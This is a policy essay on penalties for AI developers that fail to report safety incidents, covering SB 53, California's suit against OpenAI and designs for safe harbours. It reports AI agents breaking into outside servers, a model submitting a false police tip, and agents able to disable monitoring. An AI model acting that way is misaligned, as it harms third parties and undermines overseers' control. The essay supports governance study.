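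On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

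The police had reason to be annoyed, whatever became of the tip. A false lead in a murder case can send detectives after an innocent person, and only the police could check whether that had happened. Anthropic had told Australia's parliament that it would report any unauthorised access to Australian government sites within days. A false tip is different from unauthorised access, and detection took up some of the two months, but the Philadelphia case shows that a promise of prompt reporting achieves little if the developer is slow to notice incidents. However, a regulator should count it in Anthropic's favour that it searched for incidents and published what it found.

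In September, OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). It announced the pledge along with six new incidents. California's legal deadline is 15 days, so if OpenAI keeps its pledge, the public will sometimes hear of an incident before the state requires disclosure. But OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, and nobody can fine it for missing its own deadline unless the pledge becomes part of something enforceable.

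### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 can make a developer's promises enforceable. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). In February, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking this rule, over the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

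A second, broader complaint came in September, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a framework published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

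OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer one describes how the company's practices line up with legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older document doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents made most pressing. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case publishing them would be an easy way to end the argument.

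This complaint concerns risk assessments rather than incident reports, but the same section of the law sets the same maximum fine for both. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

The rule also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks because, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told *Fortune*, they choose the rules they then have to follow. A promise to run four assessments per model is much easier to break than a promise to "consider relevant risks". If California enforces detailed frameworks strictly and leaves vague ones alone, its developers will write vague ones. To prevent this, the state must also object to frameworks that are too vague, which the law allows because it penalises failure to publish a compliant document.

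The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI two months later, but apparently on other grounds.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in September and then demanded documents from OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, and other reporters covering the suit describe no separate claim under SB 53.

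Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns disclosure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's description of what the company handed over: "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

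OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its agents did. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI published far more about Hugging Face than any law required, but left more than 50 incidents out of its public count. Some of those may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching the wrong server, but nobody outside the investigation can tell without a list.

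The maximum penalties for those missing incidents would differ greatly under the two laws. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta has sued two parts of OpenAI, so 50 incidents would come to $250,000 if each counted as one violation. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report them, the maximum would have been $50 million. The $250,000 figure could be much too low, because a court might count each misleading statement, or each customer it misled, as a separate violation.

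The court orders Bonta is seeking matter more than the fines. They would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, remedies that section 22757.15 does not offer. An order to keep proper logs and hand over a full list of incidents would resemble NHTSA's two years of oversight at Cruise, and would probably improve reporting more than a $1 million penalty.

The suit may also make other developers more careful about what they publish. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and a later research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at rival labs will notice that candid research was used as evidence. Bonta can hardly ignore public documents, but he could make clear that he is suing over the incidents OpenAI didn't disclose, and seek smaller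 penalties where the company had come forward first.

Like California, other states have acted without a specific law. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face intrusion on behalf of several states.

### Federal proposals

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out. The main federal computer crime law doesn't fill the gap, because it requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access.

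The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord may improve how developers contain their agents, but its value for disclosure depends on who sees the audits, since regulators learn nothing from a report that stays inside the company.

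Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a bill with daily penalties, which would correct one of SB 53's main faults: a developer that has already missed the deadline risks little more by waiting another month. At a hypothetical rate of $100,000 a day, OpenAI would have owed $2.9 million for the 29 days it knew about the Medicare breach and told nobody in Australia. A call in the first week would have saved most of that. The size of a daily penalty matters as much as having one, as Cruise's $7,500 a day showed.

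Other federal politicians want to stop the states from regulating AI at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but the idea returned that autumn as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing the proposal. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

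Even failed attempts like these can weaken a reporting law, if Scholz is right that firms cooperate less when they doubt a law will last. SB 53 offers a less disruptive way for federal rules to take over. The Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of the state's. Developers would then file one report instead of two, but Congress would have to write such a standard first.

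### What a regulator can do with one capped fine

SB 53 gives California only two levels of an enforcement pyramid. At the bottom, the Office of Emergency Services can telephone a developer and ask for a better report. If that fails, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, about what OpenAI reportedly spends in two days on reviewing its agents' activity. The law doesn't let officials issue formal warnings, impose fines without going to court, or restrict a model.

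Because the fine depends on severity, the attorney general could still publish in advance how he means to respond to violations: perhaps a warning letter for a first report that is a few days late, $100,000 for a month's delay without a good reason, and the full $1 million for concealment or a lie. A judge would make the final decision on any fine, but developers would know that reporting late is better than not reporting. The smaller fines might not be worth pursuing, since a lawsuit over $100,000 may cost the state more than it recovers.

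Settlements can supply the middle steps that the legislature left out. To avoid a trial, a developer might agree to an outside audit of its logs, regular meetings with officials, and a larger payment if it fails to report again. But these terms require the developer's consent, and a company that doesn't much mind losing $1 million has little reason to agree.

California could also use the safety frameworks, which SB 53 already requires to cover how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI wrote its pledge of six to twelve days into its framework, it could be fined up to $1 million for missing the deadline, even for an incident the state's definition leaves out. The attorney general can't force developers to do this, but he could publicly ask each one that hadn't to explain why.

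None of this helps with incidents that developers have no duty to report, which include nearly everything that went wrong in 2026. California should therefore widen its definition of a reportable incident before it raises the fine. In September, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposed rules on which records developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

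A wider definition would bring in many minor events, and threatening a $1 million fine for each would be a mistake. Firms could get a warning the first time they report a near miss late, and a fine only if they hide one. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Legislators could start by asking the company which of its 80 incidents the new wording should cover.

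## Comparing the cases: what should set the size of a sanction

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report an incident, but the law gives little help in choosing the amount. Six cases involving AI firms offer some guidance. In the table, the delay runs from the day the firm learned of the incident to its full report, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Clear duty to report? | Delay | Who revealed it | Disclosure failure | Official response by early December 2026 | Did reporting improve? |
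|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Yes | 31 days | A city politician, in the press | Incomplete reports, one later admitted to be false | Permits suspended, $2.1 million in fines, federal oversight | Yes, but the business soon closed |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Disputed | 1 day | The victim, then OpenAI | Missed early warnings | EU questions, California lawsuit | Partly: OpenAI searched its records but filed no EU report on RubyGems |
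| OpenAI, RubyGems | Disputed | 4 months from the attack | Outside researchers | Failure to look, or concealment | Contact from the EU | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | No | At least 29 days | OpenAI | Failure to look, then a late and misdirected report | Public criticism, parliamentary hearing | OpenAI promised immediate notice |
| Anthropic, false police tip | No | 2 months, including detection | Anthropic | Slow detection and reporting | Criticism from the police | Too early to tell |
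| Google, three hacked companies | No | Nearly 2 months | Google, after a newspaper asked | Lateness | None known | Unknown |

The sample is small and skewed, since three of the six cases involve OpenAI agents that misbehaved within about nine weeks of each other. Still, Cruise was the only firm fined and the only one that broke an undisputed reporting duty. OpenAI took almost as long to report the Medicare breach after learning of it, and was not fined. So far, sanctions have depended more on the wording of the law than on how the firm behaved.

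Firms take advantage of gaps in the wording of disclosure rules. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted thefts of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Car makers similarly exploited vague federal rules on which defect documents to hand over. One told officials that a problem had nothing to do with safety, then recalled vehicles because of it. A legislature should therefore define a reportable incident clearly before it debates the size of the fine.

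### Which factors should count

**Intent** matters most to the public, but the disputes over Cruise and Sago show that regulators can rarely establish it quickly. If a regulator had to prove intent before imposing any penalty, it would seldom act in time to influence the firm's next report. Intent is more useful for setting the maximum sanction than for deciding whether to impose one.

Evidence of intent is usually in the firm's own messages and logs. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes deliberately keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. Where the law requires a developer to keep logs, a gap in them should count against the developer.

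**Delay after the firm knew** is easier to measure, and the firm controls it completely. But it accounts for only 29 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

**Failure to look** therefore needs its own penalty, which must exceed what the firm saved by not looking. OpenAI reportedly spends $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' activity. At that rate, a developer that did no reviewing for 54 days would save $27 million. EPA follows the same principle when it refuses to waive the money a polluter saved by breaking the rules.

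A penalty for poor disclosure should reflect the **harm** done by the silence, not the harm done by the incident itself. The Medicare agent did little damage, but Information Age reports that it had found a way to make a government server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI knew this for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and a criminal could have found the same flaw in that time. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). If OpenAI had been watching its agents closely enough to alert RubyGems on the first day, it might have spared RubyGems some of that work.

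**Repetition** is a good reason to escalate against a factory with several violations a year. It is a weaker reason to escalate against OpenAI for its failures over the summer, because they probably came from the same weak monitoring and no authority had yet told the company what it was doing wrong. A repeat offence should mean failing again after a regulator has pointed out the first failure. OpenAI's reports since October therefore matter more than the number of incidents it missed before then.

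**Cooperation and repair** should reduce the penalty only when officials can check what the firm has done, such as compiling a complete list of past incidents or building an alert system that works when tested, so an apology shouldn't count. Cooperation should reduce it more if it comes before the regulator finds out, since a firm that has already been caught gives up little by handing over its files.

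### A response for each kind of failure

The scale below is an inference from the six cases and from the research on mines, nursing homes and polluters. Nobody has tested it on AI developers.

| Failure | First response | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lateness | A warning and a new deadline | The firm misses the new deadline, which starts a daily fine | It files in full, and its next report is on time |
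| Misdirected or incomplete report | A phone call asking for the missing facts | A second report omits facts that staff already knew | The firm corrects its older reports unprompted |
| Failure to look | An order to search old logs, and a fine above what the firm saved | Outsiders find an incident that the search should have caught | Two unannounced audits find nothing the firm had missed |
| Concealment | A fine large enough to make silence a losing bet, and an outside audit | More hidden incidents come to light, or managers punish staff who speak up | The firm hands over a full list before officials find the rest |
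| False statement | A fine near the maximum, and referral to prosecutors | The firm repeats the lie or destroys records | It corrects the statement before anyone relies on it |

An order to stop a dangerous system is a separate matter and falls outside this scale.

Cruise would have moved up the scale quickly. Its first federal crash report, which left out the dragging, would have led to a phone call from the regulator. After the second report left it out too, the regulator could have treated the case as concealment until Cruise showed otherwise.

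RubyGems is the harder case because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company failed to look or kept quiet. Either way, the regulator should first order OpenAI to search its logs and produce the results. The internal messages that come with the results should show which happened. If OpenAI had already connected the attack to its agents in July, it would face the response for concealment.

OpenAI would have received a warning for reporting the Medicare breach late and an order to search for other breaches. It had largely begun that search by the time it testified in October. A fine for the lateness alone would have been hard to justify, because Australia had not given the company a reporting deadline.

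The response to honest lateness has to be mild enough that a firm which has missed its deadline still reports.

### How large the penalty for silence has to be

By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a firm reports when s ≤ pF: the penalty for a reported violation must not exceed the chance of discovery times the penalty for a hidden one. An AI developer also loses something when an incident becomes public, through cancelled contracts, lawsuits or a lower share price. Call that loss C. Reporting then costs s + C for certain, while silence costs F + C with probability p. The firm reports when

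s + C ≤ p(F + C).

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a firm $50 million and carries no fine. If the firm hides the incident, outsiders have a one in five chance of discovering it, and discovery costs the firm the same $50 million plus a penalty of F million for its silence. The firm reports only if 50 ≤ 0.2(F + 50), so even with no fine for reporting, the penalty for silence must be large, at least $200 million.

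The next table repeats the calculation for other chances of discovery. The last column shows the yearly turnover at which a 3% fine equals the required penalty.

| Chance of discovery | Smallest sufficient penalty for silence | Turnover at which 3% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million | $31.7 billion |
| 10% | $450 million | $15 billion |
| 20% | $200 million | $6.7 billion |
| 50% | $50 million | $1.7 billion |

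California's $1 million cap is far too low for an incident like this. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the firm has a financial reason to report only incidents whose publicity would cost it less than $250,000. For it to have a financial reason to report the $50 million incident, the chance of discovery would have to be about 98%.

The EU's limit looks ample by comparison, but only if the firm expects to pay. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, about three times what the example requires. If its lawyers think the research exemption gives it a two in three chance of escaping the fine, the fine has to be three times as large to have the same effect, which takes the whole €600 million. Settling what the exemption covers would therefore strengthen the EU's law without raising any fine.

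Better detection has a similar effect. If the chance of discovery rises from one in five to one in two, the necessary penalty falls from $200 million to $50 million. That is still 50 times California's cap, so California needs a higher cap as well as better detection.

The example assumes that a firm loses no more when its silence is discovered than it would have lost by disclosing. It often loses more, because customers and investors resent having been misled. If the loss on discovery were $100 million, the penalty would need to be only $150 million, and if the loss were $250 million, the firm would report even without a fine. General Motors recorded a $478 million charge related to Cruise's suspension and restructuring, more than 200 times the fines Cruise paid. Only part of that charge resulted from the omission, but an executive deciding whether to stay silent should consider more than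 the fines.

Confidential reporting encourages disclosure by lowering the cost of coming forward rather than by punishing silence. If a confidential report cost the firm $10 million instead of $50 million, the firm would report without any fine, because silence would already cost it 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, on average. In this example, confidentiality has the same effect as a $200 million penalty. It also removes the outside check that caught Cruise, though a regulator could keep some of that check by sharing the report with the victim and with other agencies.

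The formula also limits how far a daily fine for lateness can grow. Suppose the penalty for silence is $300 million and the other figures stay the same. Silence then costs the firm 0.2 × $350 million, or $70 million, on average. A late report already costs $50 million in publicity, so once the late fine passes $20 million, the firm is better off saying nothing. At $500,000 a day, the fine reaches that level in 40 days. A legislature that wants the daily fine to run longer has to raise the penalty for silence.

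### Evidence on the chance of discovery

The one-in-five detection probability in these examples is a guess. No one has measured the actual probability for AI incidents, and the study that seems closest measures something else.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, and matched them to 21 companies listed on American stock exchanges. They then searched each company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from the 12 months after each incident.

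| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or investigation that followed from it | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases.

All 307 incidents were already public, or they wouldn't have been in the database. The study therefore leaves out incidents that companies kept secret, and its 1.3% figure is not the share of AI incidents that come to light. The companies also didn't necessarily break the law, because they must disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of these incidents may not have met that standard. The sample also excludes privately owned companies, which at the time included OpenAI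 and Anthropic.

The study does show that securities filings are a poor place to look for AI incidents. A regulator reading them would have found about one in 77 of the incidents that journalists had already reported. Most of the seven that appeared in some form had a financial effect or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow, for example, disclosed a charge of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed more severe incidents more often, but with only seven cases they could easily have missed such a pattern.

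*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar result. It compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved described in their filings before and afterwards. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk in either set of filings. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The study shares some data with the smaller one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that developers and users reported too little.

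One response is to require the filings to cover AI risks, as *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper points to the SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents, which gives companies four days to report an incident that matters to investors. Liability for misleading filings would make silence riskier. But a rule limited to incidents that matter to investors would miss the Medicare breach, because it was trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, even though it was serious for the agency that ran the server.

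Identifying the agents would probably achieve more. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its developer. Outsiders needed four months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. If victims could trace agents reliably, a developer would struggle to hide an attack on another company. Attribution wouldn't help with incidents that stay on the developer's own servers, where the regulator would still have to rely on audits and staff who are willing to talk.

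A regulator could check developers' reports against cloud companies' security logs, much as researchers checked nursing homes' reports against hospital bills. This would give it a better basis for a fine than a guess, but only for incidents that show up in those logs.

### What is different about AI developers

The older research covers thousands of factories, hundreds of nursing homes and many mines. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator can't compare 50 similar cases to learn what works, as economists could with polluters.

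These companies are also far richer than the firms in those studies. Fines averaging $48,000 were enough to influence American paper mills. But when a developer has tens of millions of dollars at stake in a single disclosure, a fixed cap on fines soon becomes too low to matter, whereas a percentage of turnover at least grows with the company.

Frontier developers also hold no permit like the ones Cruise lost. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a bill before the US Congress called the FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting and independent audits with an emergency authority. Such an authority would be valuable when a model is dangerous, but using it to punish bad paperwork could discourage reports, as the threat of closure may have done at Sago.

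AI also changes faster than regulators reach decisions. If a fine takes effect only after two years of appeals, the model may be out of use and the people who ran it may have left. A modest penalty within weeks is likely to do more to improve the next report. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports, like those in the EU's Code of Practice, so that officials hear of a severe incident while the firm is still investigating it.

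The possibility of irreversible harm is the strongest reason to depart from the older model. Tit-for-tat depends on another round in which the regulator can respond. If a developer hides a near miss and the same weakness later causes a catastrophe, the regulator may have no useful response left. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio for AI is similar, a law that covers only actual harm will miss most of the warnings. These are reasons to penalize a developer severely for hiding a dangerous near miss, and not at all for the near miss itself.

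Regulators are weak almost everywhere. California's regulator has to go to court for any fine, and Australia doesn't have one yet. The European Commission was still assessing answers to its questions in early December, Stanciuc reports. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them. In Australia, emails and text messages tabled in parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, Information Age reports. When an incident embarrasses both a firm and an agency, that agency shouldn't judge the firm's delay in disclosing it.

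### Safe harbours and the negligence objection

A weak regulator may do better to make reporting safer than to make silence more expensive. Wei and Heim's framework is useful here. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether they concern safety, security or rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
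- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the system hides the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

Several of these choices directly affect a firm's decision whether to report. Having more parties who report raises the chance of discovery, confidentiality reduces the harm from publicity, and a promise about what the recipient of a report will do lowers the expected penalty for reporting. A safe harbour is one such promise, which protects a firm from some legal consequences if it reports early and truthfully.

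The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the airline regulator, runs it and removes the names from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied it, but only 23 of 800 companies took part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's approach to incident reporting. AI developers compete fiercely, dislike sharing technical details, and have almost no unions to help run a reporting system. Aviation's system also relies heavily on individual employees, such as pilots, who describe what they saw and have much less to protect than an AI company reporting on itself.

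GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for developers, to encourage candid and early reports. The main argument for them is that firms can't predict the consequences of reporting. Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons that people and companies give for staying silent. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, but the fear is reasonable. Two weeks after OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether the company could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). OpenAI wasn't prosecuted, but the next company can't be sure of the same outcome.

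The objection to safe harbours is that they excuse negligence. A developer could run its agents without proper safeguards, file a report each time an agent broke into somebody's server, and carry on without paying anything, while the victims received only an explanation.

This is a serious objection, but punishing negligence even when a firm reports it makes reporting harder to encourage. The firm in the earlier example loses $50 million from publicity if it reports. If its negligence also deserves a $30 million fine whether or not it reports, reporting costs it $80 million. When a hidden incident has a one in five chance of discovery, the extra penalty for silence then has to be at least $320 million, compared with $200 million without the negligence fine. When the chance is one in two, $80 million is enough. A regulator that catches most hidden incidents can therefore punish negligence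 and still receive reports. A regulator that catches few of them and can fine only $1 million can't do both, and should probably prioritize getting reports.

Some designs offer a compromise. The law could bar officials from using a firm's report against it but still let them punish negligence they prove with other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines protection from liability with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved independent auditors could help catch misreporting. This gives firms a reason to report accurately, though it doesn't punish the carelessness that caused the incident.

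Near misses are the easiest cases to start with. Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it did no harm. A pilot could protect those reports, along with a developer's first report of minor harm if it arrives on time. It should leave victims free to sue and exclude any developer that already knew about the weakness and had done nothing. GovAI also wants developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that the repairs are made, which would stop a firm from reporting the same fault every few months under protection.

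To test such a pilot, officials should draw one sample of incidents from outside records before it and another after it, and check whether developers had reported a larger share of the second. The number of reports would be a misleading test, because firms could send in trivial ones.
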